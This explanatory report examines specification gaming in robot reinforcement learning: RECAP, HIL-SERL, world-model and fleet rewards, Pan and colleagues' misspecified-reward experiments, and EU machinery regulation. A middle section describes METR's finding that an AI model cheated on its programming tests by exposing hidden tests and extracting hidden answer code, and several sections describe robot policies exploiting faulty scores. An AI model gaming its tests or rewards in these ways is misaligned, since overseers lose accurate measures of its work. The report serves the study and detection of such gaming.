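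The researchers also ran policies from this training on two physical arms. Across four tasks with 50 trials each, average success rose from 17.5% to 38.5%. The four tasks did not include the pushing tasks, so the researchers' pushcut result comes only from simulation.

### RECAP: practice that people label

Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose models for controlling robots, brought reinforcement learning to physical robots with a method called RECAP. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, applied it to a vision-language-action model as follows:

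1. They pretrained the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. They also trained a value function, a separate network that predicts how many steps remain before the task succeeds.
2. They fine-tuned the policy on demonstrations of one task.
3. The robot practised. People labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator took over to correct a mistake.
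4. The researchers retrained the value function on all the data for that task, including the new attempts and their labels.
5. The value function estimated how much each recorded action helped. A program marked the action "positive" if this estimate, the advantage, was above a threshold, and "negative" otherwise. It always marked human corrections positive.
6. The policy learned to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the mark as an extra input.
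7. When the robot worked, the policy received the positive mark, so it produced the kind of action that had carried that mark in training.

The researchers could repeat steps 3 to 6. Each time, they restarted from the pretrained networks, which helped prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds.

The reward is −1 for each step, with a large extra penalty C at the end of a failed attempt. The value V of a situation is the total reward that the value function expects from there to the end. The advantage of an action, judged N steps later, is

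A = (reward over the N steps) + V(after) − V(before).

Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot did 100 steps' worth of work in 50. If the later prediction is 970, the advantage is −20, because the robot did only 30 steps' worth of work in those 50 steps.

Training therefore relies on the person's label and the value function's prediction, either of which could be wrong. If a badly folded shirt looks nearly finished, the value function might predict only 200 more steps. The advantage would then be 750, and the program would mark the bad fold as a good action.

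RECAP has some protection against this because its value function trains on the outcome of each attempt before scoring the actions in it. Robometer had no such correction in the *CriticHack* experiments and kept rewarding the wrong drawer. But retraining cannot correct an error in the human labels.

The small number of attempts also makes a robot less likely to find a shortcut. In the simplest laundry task, Amin and colleagues collected 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds. A shortcut that turns up by chance once in 10,000 attempts has about a 6% chance of appearing in 600. They describe their exploration as largely greedy, relying on randomness in the policy and on human corrections to find new solutions.

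### What RECAP counted as success

Raters judged each attempt on several measures of quality, which the researchers combined into one label. An attempt also had to finish within a time limit to count as a success. In the table, throughput means successful completions per hour.

| Task | What success required | Result of practice on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | One item folded and stacked in the right place within 200 seconds | Throughput up 50% over two rounds, with success above 90% |
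| Fold varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | The shirt correctly folded and stacked within 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | Every step completed within 200 seconds, with no critical mistake such as a spill | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Assemble a cardboard box | The box folded, labelled and stacked in a crate within 600 seconds | Throughput doubled after two rounds, having fallen after the first |

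These gains are relative to a policy already trained on demonstrations of the same task. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The developers ran the comparison themselves, but human labels make the results more convincing than a learned model's scores would.

Another experiment shows how closely the robot's learned behaviour follows the raters' labels. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position from which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. The raters' stricter condition changed the behaviour. If they had accepted either side of the collar, training would not have favoured a collar facing up.

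The reward also encourages the policy to hurry. A faster method has a higher expected reward if the average number of steps it saves exceeds its added probability of failure times C. The robot takes 50 steps a second, so saving 20 seconds saves 1,000 steps. If C were 10,000, that saving would offset up to ten more failures in every 100 attempts. The designers may accept this trade-off, since the score includes both speed and failure. Damage that the raters don't mark, such as a stretched seam, doesn't lower the reward.

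### HIL-SERL: practice that a classifier labels

HIL-SERL, which trained physical arms to assemble electronics and furniture, uses an automatic success classifier to determine the reward in most of its tasks. A person first steers the arm to produce examples of success and failure. Luo and colleagues typically collected 200 successful and 1,000 unsuccessful data points in about five minutes, then trained the classifier on the camera images. The policy gets a positive reward only when the classifier detects success. Tasks that involve grasping also include a small penalty for operating the gripper, to discourage needless opening and closing.

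When the classifier accepts a failure or rejects a success, people add more such examples and retrain it. The finished classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate on test data, but that may not be enough when a policy is trained to maximize reward. If a classifier had an independent 5% chance of accepting each image of a failure, 99.4% of failed attempts lasting 100 images would earn a reward at some point. Real errors tend to cluster in particular situations, which would make chance rewards much rarer, but training would push the policy towards those situations.

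The policy then practises with a person ready to take over:

1. The arm acts, and the program stores what happened.
2. If the arm gets stuck or heads for trouble, the person steers it for a while. The program stores these corrections with both the demonstrations and the practice data.
3. Training draws equally from the two sets of data and adjusts the policy to earn more reward.
4. The person intervenes less often as the arm improves.

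The person can also distort the reward signal, in effect giving the policy credit for the person's own work. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly steering the arm all the way to success early in training, because the algorithm then overestimates how well the policy is doing.

After six hours of training, two arms running the resulting policy fitted a timing belt in 100% of trials, compared with 2% for imitation learning. A chain of three such policies assembled a whole IKEA shelf in 10 out of 10 trials, while imitation learning succeeded in 1 out of 10. In another demonstration, the arm installed a memory card, a drive and a USB cable on a computer's motherboard, and the computer started. A successful boot is good evidence that the parts were in place, because it does not depend on the classifier.

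### Reward code that a language model writes

Eureka and later systems have a language model write the program that scores the robot. Wan and colleagues distinguish systems that rank these programs by a separate measure of task performance from those that only check whether the code runs. Checking that the code runs would not have caught the mistake in the Lego task, because a program that measures the height of the wrong face still runs without errors.

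Ranking gives better protection if the separate measure is sound. A reward that teaches an arm to flip its brick would rank low if the measure were the number of finished stacks. But if the measure has its own loophole, generating more candidate rewards makes it more likely that one of them leads to a policy that exploits it. If each reward program independently has a 5% chance of producing such a policy, and such a policy always ranks first, then with 16 programs there is a 56% chance that the top-ranked policy exploits the loophole.

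Language models can save engineers from writing a reward for every task, but someone still has to specify the outcome. The Code-as-Monitor system uses model-written code to detect failures, so it would miss any failure that the code doesn't describe.

### Practice inside a learned world model

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen when a robot acts, often as video. It can replace a simulator with hand-written physics. Researchers also use world models to produce rewards. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes SRPO, a method that uses a world model to reward a policy for progress throughout a task.

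Wan and colleagues describe the dangerous error as a generated video that shows success where the real robot would have failed. Suppose a careful grasp really succeeds 60% of the time, and the world model shows 5% of its failures as successes. The grasp then appears to succeed 62% of the time. Suppose a careless grasp really succeeds 30% of the time, but the model shows 60% of its failures as successes, perhaps because it tends to draw a nearby object as if the gripper held it. The careless grasp then appears to succeed 72% of the time, so training favours it.

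The simulated floor that gave energy to sinking robots had the same fault, but this case may be harder to notice because a false grasp in a generated video may look ordinary. A hardware trial would still reveal the failure. To fix it, engineers need recordings of what really happens in the situations that the network predicts badly, because they cannot shorten a time step or correct an equation as they could in a physics simulator.

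The generated videos must be judged separately. In VeoEval, one of the systems in the survey, a person scores every generated attempt. In GigaWorld-1, people rate a sample for task success and realism, and a vision-language model trained on their ratings scores the rest. Using that model's ratings as a reward would let a policy exploit errors in either the video generator or the rating model.

### Fleets that learn from their own work

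A company with many robots can record their work and train the next version of the policy on the recordings, but people cannot watch them all. At five seconds per recording, judging the 5 million picks that Robin made each day would take about 870 people working eight-hour shifts. The company could use an automatic judge instead, but Wan and colleagues found across about 150 methods that judgements that are easier to obtain and more frequent tend to be weaker evidence of whether the robot did the task.

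Filtering matters more when the recordings show the robot's own attempts rather than human demonstrations, because it then becomes a form of reinforcement learning. The filter multiplies each behaviour's share of the training data by that behaviour's chance of passing, and the next policy produces new recordings with the new shares.

Suppose 98% of attempts use a careful method that passes the filter 80% of the time, and 2% use a shortcut that always passes but fails the customer. If each new policy reproduces the recordings that passed, the ratio of shortcut attempts to careful ones grows by 25% every round. The shortcut makes up 6% of attempts after five rounds, 16% after ten and 64% after twenty. This would meet all three tests for specification gaming, even though nobody has written a reward function.

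Sirius, a research system, keeps people in this process by having an operator take over in difficult situations. Training weights those corrections by how reliable the robot has been there before. Sirius-Fleet uses world models to predict failures across a fleet and request help, and relaxes its thresholds as the policies improve. This saves human effort, but people may miss a failure that the world models do not predict. If a company treated every recording without a request for help as a success, training would reinforce the missed failures.

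### What runs outside the laboratory

ANYmal and Spot, whose makers trained their walking policies in simulation, are still the clearest examples of reinforcement learning in working robots. For robots that handle objects, the best-documented commercial results come from imitation learning.

Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its models. Weave's robots fold laundry at a laundromat in San Francisco, and remote workers intervene when needed. Adding Weave's own data to pretraining cut missed grasps by 42% and interventions by 50%. Ultra's robots pack orders in customers' warehouses, and one worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. These figures come from real work, although both companies have an interest in good results.

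The charted results all come from models that developers fine-tuned on demonstrations, without RECAP. However, Ultra says that human interventions continually produce data for the next model, so retraining on a fleet's work is already part of a commercial system. Ultra does not describe an automatic judge that filters this data.

Robots trained with RECAP have run outside the laboratory for hours at a time. Physical Intelligence says in *π∗0.6* (2025) that the robot assembled 59 boxes for chocolates in a factory, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and made espresso from 5:30 in the morning until 11:30 at night. The research paper gives the espresso run as 13 hours, rather than the 18 hours those times imply. Amin (2026), the conference version of the paper, calls the laundry run "hours-long deployment", a much weaker claim than continuing service for a customer.

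| System | Where it ran | Did a reward train the policy? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal and Spot | Industrial sites | Yes, in simulation | In service |
| Weave and Ultra | Laundromat and warehouses | No, in the published results | Measured commercial use |
| RECAP | Factory, home and espresso machine | Yes, on physical robots | Demonstrations lasting hours |
| HIL-SERL and *SimpleVLA-RL* | Laboratory | Yes | Research trials |

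AgiBot, a partner of Physical Intelligence, has deployed its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system in a manufacturing pilot with Longcheer Technology, according to The Robot Report. The article gives no success rates and does not describe the reward, so the pilot is evidence of commercial interest but provides little information about how easily the score could be gamed.

Physical Intelligence's newer releases could make these methods easier to adopt. Its π0.7 model, from April 2026, accepts labels for the speed and quality of a task and can learn from episodes that robots collected themselves, according to ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with Untrained Skills*. If an automatic judge assigned the quality labels, asking the model for high quality would request the kind of behavior that judge had scored highly.

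According to a timeline on its website, Physical Intelligence announced a method in March 2026 for fast reinforcement learning on precise tasks with a few hours of data, and in October a test version of a service for outside developers. The service lets them upload data, fine-tune models and run them on their own robots. The company reportedly had no revenue as of October 2026, according to Sacra's *Physical Intelligence*, a profile on a company-research site, so the launch is weak evidence of widespread use.

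Researchers are also applying reinforcement learning to driving. *Pure Vision Language Action (VLA) Models* (2025), a survey, says reinforcement learning can improve how vision-language-action models drive in unfamiliar situations. Wan and colleagues describe HACO, a method that trains a driving policy in simulation while a person stands ready to take over. It discourages the policy from relying on further takeovers. A policy could game a score that discourages takeovers by driving dangerously in ways the person does not notice.

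These research results do not show that any car now in service was trained with a reward. The recall reports from Waymo and Tesla don't establish whether any was.

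## Will specification gaming become common in robots at work?

Specification gaming will probably become more common in working robots, especially where a trained model decides whether the robot did its task. The argument that it will become a frequent fault has three premises:

1. Companies will train more working robots to maximise imperfect scores.
2. Abler learners exploit the faults in such scores more.
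3. Testing will miss the resulting behaviour before it reaches customers.

The argument needs all three premises. If companies trained robots only by imitation, the robots would have no score to exploit. If more capable robots simply did their tasks better, a faulty score would matter less as robots improved. If testing caught gaming, it would be common in development but rare at work, which may already be true of walking robots.

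### Will companies train more robots on imperfect scores?

Speed is the main commercial reason to expect specification gaming to become common in robots at work. Imitation doesn't train a robot to work faster than the people it copies, whereas practice with RECAP at least doubled hourly output on three of Physical Intelligence's four tasks.

Imitation may still be enough for many jobs. Weave's laundry robots and Ultra's packing robots do paid work with policies fine-tuned on demonstrations. A robot that folds shirts slowly can be worth buying if it is cheap and runs all night. Imitation will probably last longest in jobs like that, and be replaced first where customers pay by the item and a robot that is a few seconds slower can't make a profit. This is a guess about business that experiments can't settle.

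A better objection is that many jobs can be checked easily and accurately. When a robot puts a parcel in a chute, a scanner at the other end can confirm that the right parcel arrived. Blocking a camera or moving the wrong parcel won't produce the correct scan, so a reward based on the scan leaves the robot little to exploit.

But the scan only confirms where the parcel went. Suppose a careful policy delivers 600 parcels an hour and damages 0.5% of them, while a rougher one delivers 660 and damages 3%. The rough policy scores higher on scans. If each damaged parcel costs the company as much as ten good deliveries earn, the careful policy is worth 597 − 30 = 567 good deliveries an hour and the rough one about 640 − 198 = 442. The company could add damage claims to the score, but these arrive days later and may not show which robot did the damage.

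*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in language models trained on mathematics and code. An automatic check of the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning, even though such a check seems hard to game.

Most physical tasks lack even a check as good as the scan. Wan and colleagues give four reasons why robots are harder to score than mathematics or code:

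- a program usually has to infer success from imperfect sensors
- each test on a real robot takes time
- the verdict may have to come before the task ends, because one wrong action can break something
- quality is a matter of degree, so a single pass or fail leaves much out

They also found that benchmarks which check safety separately from success agree on one point: policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

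Using an automatic judge to choose among human demonstrations is less risky than using it to supply the reward in training. The demonstrators have not learned which behaviour the judge scores highly, so its errors tend to average out, whereas training on its reward pushes a robot towards behaviour that it overrates. A company could therefore use many more automatic judges without much more gaming, as long as it kept them out of the training loop, but retraining a fleet on its own recordings that the judges had approved would put them back in.

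The premise is likely to hold for robots that handle varied objects at speed. It is less likely to hold for robots whose finished work is checked by a reliable scan or sensor, and for those that can justify their cost by copying people.

### Do abler learners exploit a faulty score more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by giving learners of different ability the same faulty rewards. They used four simulations: highway traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the video game Riverraid. For each, they defined a true reward and one or more proxies that differed from it, for a total of nine proxies. They trained policies on the proxies and measured how well those policies did on the true reward.

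They measured ability mainly by the size of the neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. The table shows what happened as the networks grew.

| Simulation | What was wrong with the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalised acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalised lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
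| Traffic | Used average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measured speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalised harm to health too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ignored political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gave too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Used medical risk instead of the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

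The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell sharply once the network passed a certain size, because the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

The clearest example involves cars joining a highway from a ramp. The policy controlled some of the cars, and simulated human drivers controlled the rest. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which let everyone else drive faster.

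An example with invented numbers shows how average speed can rise even though the average journey takes longer. There are 20 cars on a one-kilometre stretch of road, and one is waiting to merge. If it merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds, but the stopped car takes ten minutes. Average speed rises from 20 to 23.75 metres per second while the car stands still, but the average journey lengthens from 50 to 68 seconds.

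The researchers also varied ability through finer control and longer training. When the traffic policy could control acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In Riverraid, training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement raised both rewards at first, but long training eventually lowered the true reward.

A proxy can fail like this even when it looks accurate. In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were still clearly positively correlated across the trained policy's runs. But the most closely correlated pairs did not lead to gaming, so a close match offers some protection.

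Some of the five failures are debatable. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and restrictions low on average. It did badly only because the researchers counted early restrictions as politically damaging. In the insulin task, the larger network reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which cost $0.32 a unit, compared with $1,350 for an emergency visit. At those prices, about 4,200 extra units cost as much as one visit. A patient who could afford the insulin might prefer the larger network's treatment.

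The three traffic failures are more convincing, and a car is at least a kind of robot. But the researchers chose the faults, so we can't use five out of nine to estimate how often a real reward would fail. None of the experiments used a robot arm or a physical machine.

Greater ability can also prevent gaming, and might have done so for the arm that flipped its Lego brick instead of stacking it. In Riverraid, larger networks flew better under the faulty reward and so scored more points. A stronger learner is more likely to find whichever behaviour the faulty score ranks highest, whether that is the intended behaviour or, as on the highway, a shortcut.

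Robot experiments have tested this less directly. In the *CriticHack* drawer task, the arm opened the wrong drawer far more often when a selector optimised strongly for Robometer's score. The researchers did not compare small and large policies, so this result is evidence only about the strength of optimisation.

### A software agent that cheated on its test

Newer evidence about very able learners comes from software. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

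The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In some tasks, it submitted intermediate answers containing code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
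|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measure of the model's ability. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

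This shows that a capable system may exploit a faulty test often enough to make the result nearly useless. It is weaker evidence that ability causes cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in the same software setup, but Transformer notes that its 11.3-hour result roughly matches that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If METR tested both in that setup, two models of similar ability cheated at different rates. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect the rate.

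The result may not carry over to robots. The programming agent worked on the same computer system as its test, so it could look for the answers. An arm that folds laundry can't read the program that scores it, and can affect the score only through what the camera records. GPT-5.6 Sol can also reason in words about how someone will evaluate it, whereas a policy that only outputs joint movements has no obvious way to plan around an evaluation.

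The model's cheating also arose differently from the robots'. METR did not train the model on these tasks, so the model did not learn to cheat from METR's score. The behaviour may have carried over from earlier training. A robot could acquire similar behaviour if a large language model planned its work and had access to the software that recorded the results. Such a robot would be much more like the model METR tested than a walking policy is.

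### Does pretraining keep a robot close to human behaviour?

The main objection to expecting more gaming as robots become more capable is that a modern vision-language-action model first learns from many human demonstrations, whereas the networks in Pan and colleagues' experiments learned from a reward alone. Developers can then penalise the model for moving far from what the demonstrations taught it, so it should improve on human methods without inventing strange ones.

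The penalty is the β term from the drawer experiments, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the initial policy. Wang and colleagues describe this penalty as standard in language models trained on human preferences.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, a theoretical paper, offers a simple way to see what this penalty can do. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a faulty reward into two parts:

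r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is how acceptable a behaviour really is, s is an irrelevant feature that the reward also favours, and α is the weight on the real part. The paper gives an example in which training lowers true acceptance even though the reward had seemed to predict it well.

This example uses invented numbers for a robot, with α = 0.5. A careful method succeeds 90% of the time but looks plain to the judge (q = 0.9, s = 0.2), for a reward of 0.55. A shortcut succeeds 30% of the time but looks impressive (q = 0.3, s = 1), for a reward of 0.65. Before training, the policy uses the shortcut in 10% of attempts. Training multiplies each method's share by exp(r/β) and rescales the shares to add up to 1.

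| Penalty β | Share of attempts using the shortcut | True success |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 84% |
| 1 | 11% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 63% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 33% |

A strong penalty almost stops the shortcut from spreading, but it would also slow the spread of a better method, much as stopping the drawer training early did.

The starting policy matters too. If it never uses the shortcut, multiplying the shortcut's share by any number leaves it at zero. If it uses the shortcut once in a million attempts, β must fall to about 0.007 before the shortcut appears in more than half of attempts, compared with about 0.046 if it starts at 10%. A penalty about six times weaker is therefore enough to offset a starting rate 100,000 times lower. In practice, a robot trained on a few hundred attempts would probably never try the rare shortcut, so pretraining gives good protection against behaviour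 that no demonstrator would show.

It gives much less protection against ordinary mistakes. The policy in the drawer experiments sometimes opened the wrong drawer even before it practised with Robometer. People also cut corners, and a policy trained on recordings of them may learn a rough way to fold a shirt along with the good ones. Practising with a faulty score could then lead the policy to use the rough way more often.

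Developers also don't always use the penalty. *SimpleVLA-RL*, in which an arm learned to push the can, omitted it, and RECAP restarts from the pretrained networks instead. None of these robot studies tested how the strength of the penalty affects gaming.

Large language models are also pretrained on human writing, and METR's result shows that this did not keep GPT-5.6 Sol from cheating. The objection does give strong reason to doubt that pretrained robots will behave bizarrely, like a creature that vibrates across the floor. It suggests that their gaming will look like careless human work, which may be harder to notice.

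### Will testing miss it?

A company can test the automatic judge, the policy trained with it, or both. Most research has tested judges by counting how often they agree with people about fixed sets of recordings. That is a reasonable test for a judge that will choose among recordings. A judge used as a reward must also be right about behaviour that first appears during training, because training will produce whatever the judge overrates.

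Researchers have studied this for language models. Wan and colleagues cite work that measures how far a model can be trained against a reward model before its true performance declines. They also cite an experiment in which a weak judge reported gains that independent judges did not confirm, and the gap grew during training. They call the question "largely undeveloped" in robotics. Developers of robot reward models report their own tests of how well each model resists gaming, and no shared benchmark compares the models. The *CriticHack* experiments are a rare case in which researchers measured how a robot's reward model affected the policy.

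Wan and colleagues propose a measure that anyone training a robot on an automatic judge could report. An engineer takes the first and last versions of the policy and scores both with the training judge. Other judges, which played no part in the training, score the same two versions. The measure is

gain according to the unseen judges / gain according to the training judge.

Suppose the scores are as follows.

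| Who scores the policy | First version | Last version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training judge | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| The unseen judges, on average | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The ratio is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, so a quarter of the claimed improvement shows up in the unseen judges' scores. The ratio would be 1 if all of it showed up there and 0 if none did. A negative ratio means that the unseen judges scored the policy lower than before. Wan and colleagues advise reporting both gains with the ratio, because the ratio becomes unstable when the training judge's gain is small.

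One *CriticHack* run is an example of a bad result. While a selector optimised Robometer's score, the average score rose by 0.49, from 0.30 to 0.79. True successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, which lowered the success rate by 0.125. If we use the true outcome in place of the unseen judges, the ratio is about −0.26 (−0.125 / 0.49).

The measure depends on the judges having different weaknesses. Training on RoboReward also increased wrong-drawer openings, so a panel of RoboReward models might have scored much of Robometer's false gain as real. A person or a sensor on the drawer would be a better judge than another RoboReward model. The judges must also score on comparable scales, or the ratio will reflect the difference in scales.

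The ratio is one of nine measures that the survey recommends. Others are less novel but would make published results easier to check. The survey recommends that developers state how many independent attempts each success rate is based on, count accepted failures separately from rejected successes, and state what kind of recording the judge saw. In the GE-Sim 2.0 system, the judge's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real video and video generated by a world model, which its developers attributed to flaws in the generated video.

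Retraining can also invalidate a sound test result. Suppose engineers set an alarm so that it misses 5% of failures in a sample of the robot's work. That figure holds only while later work resembles the sample. If the engineers then train the policy to avoid setting off the alarm, the policy may learn to fail in ways that the alarm does not detect. They would have to measure the alarm's error rate again after each round of training.

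Pan and colleagues tried to detect gaming without knowing the true reward. Their detectors compared a new policy's actions with those of a small, trusted policy in the same situations, and flagged large differences. One detector, which measured the average difference, rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 81% of the time on a highway-merging task whose proxy had the right aims but weighted them wrongly. Guessing would give 50%. On the COVID task, the same detector scored only 45%. Every detector they tried scored below 60% on at least one task. A detector of this kind would also flag a welcome invention, such as a better way to move a can, so a person would still have to check what it flagged.

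Sudden changes in policies' behavior also make testing difficult. A company might test its reward thoroughly with one network, find no gaming, and then train a larger network on the same reward. The earlier result would be only weak evidence of how the new policy will behave.

But these are mostly problems with judging a policy by its score, and a company can also look at the work. An engineer can see that a robot takes the wrong item without knowing why. Customers will complain to a laundry about badly folded shirts and return parcels to a warehouse, whether or not anyone measured the reward model.

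How soon someone notices depends on the number of attempts. Suppose an update raises the share of wrong items from 1% to 2%. In a test of 100 attempts, there is a 40% chance of seeing one wrong item or none, which would look like no change. In 5,000 attempts, the company would expect about 100 wrong items instead of 50, and the difference would be plain. The company could miss the change in a small laboratory test, but would find it within days in a busy warehouse where wrong items are recorded.

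Gaming will therefore be hardest to catch when it causes harm that nobody records and the customer can't see, such as extra wear on a gearbox or strain on a seam. The premise is plausible for this kind of harm, but weak over a period of months for faults that customers notice. Even then, a company may discover those faults only after releasing the update.

### Do the rules require a test of the task?

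Rules could make companies test for the intended task even when customers do not require it. The most important new rule is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Machines on the market under the old directive by that date can remain on sale.

The Regulation is mainly about injury. It defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and the manufacturer must assess and reduce the risk from each hazard. Most of the detailed requirements apply only if the machine presents the relevant hazard. For instance, a machine must not drop a piece it is holding, which matters for a robot carrying a steel casting above a walkway but not for one that drops a T-shirt on a table.

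A few provisions come closer to covering specification gaming. The table shows how they would apply to the arm that opened the wrong drawer, assuming nobody could get hurt.

| What the Regulation requires | Would it catch the wrong drawer? |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer must assess risks, including those from foreseeable changes in a machine's self-evolving behaviour | No, since the mistake injures nobody |
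| The control system of a self-evolving machine must not cause actions beyond its "defined task and movement space" | Probably not, since the rule depends on a hazard and the task might just be "open drawers" |
| Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on safety decisions, kept for a year | No, since choosing a drawer is not a safety decision |
| Machines must be "fit for their function" | Perhaps, but the requirement includes no test of function |

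The requirement that a robot be fit for its function applies whether or not there is a hazard, so it is the best legal basis for objecting to a robot that games its score. But a robot that opens the right drawer most of the time might well meet this requirement, and the manufacturer decides how to show that it does.

It is also unclear which robots count as self-evolving. Intertek (2025), a product certification company, notes that the Regulation has no explicit technical definition of the term. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* suggests that the term may include a trained model whose parameters no longer change. The rule about a defined task would then cover a robot with a frozen policy, such as a walking robot trained in simulation. Intertek sells advice and testing, so it has an interest in a broad reading, and a court could take a narrower one.

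The Regulation has special approval procedures for some machine learning systems, but only those that ensure a safety function. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, the wording covers AI-based safety systems without naming AI. It would include a network that stops an arm when a person comes near, but not a policy that only chooses and moves parcels.

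The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), passed in July 2026, makes this division clearer. It amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to a recital, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for automation, better performance or quality control unrelated to safety do not have one. A reward model that checks whether shirts are well folded would count as quality control of this kind, although it is the part that a policy would exploit.

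The same law moves machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies directly to products. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must be health and safety requirements, so they are unlikely to make a manufacturer show that a parcel robot does what its customer wants.

Standards for industrial robots have a similar gap. The main international one, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025 and sets safety requirements. ISO 9283 describes performance tests, but these measure such things as how accurately and repeatably an arm reaches a commanded position. An arm could pass them and still reach for the wrong drawer, because the tests supply the position that a learned policy would have to choose.
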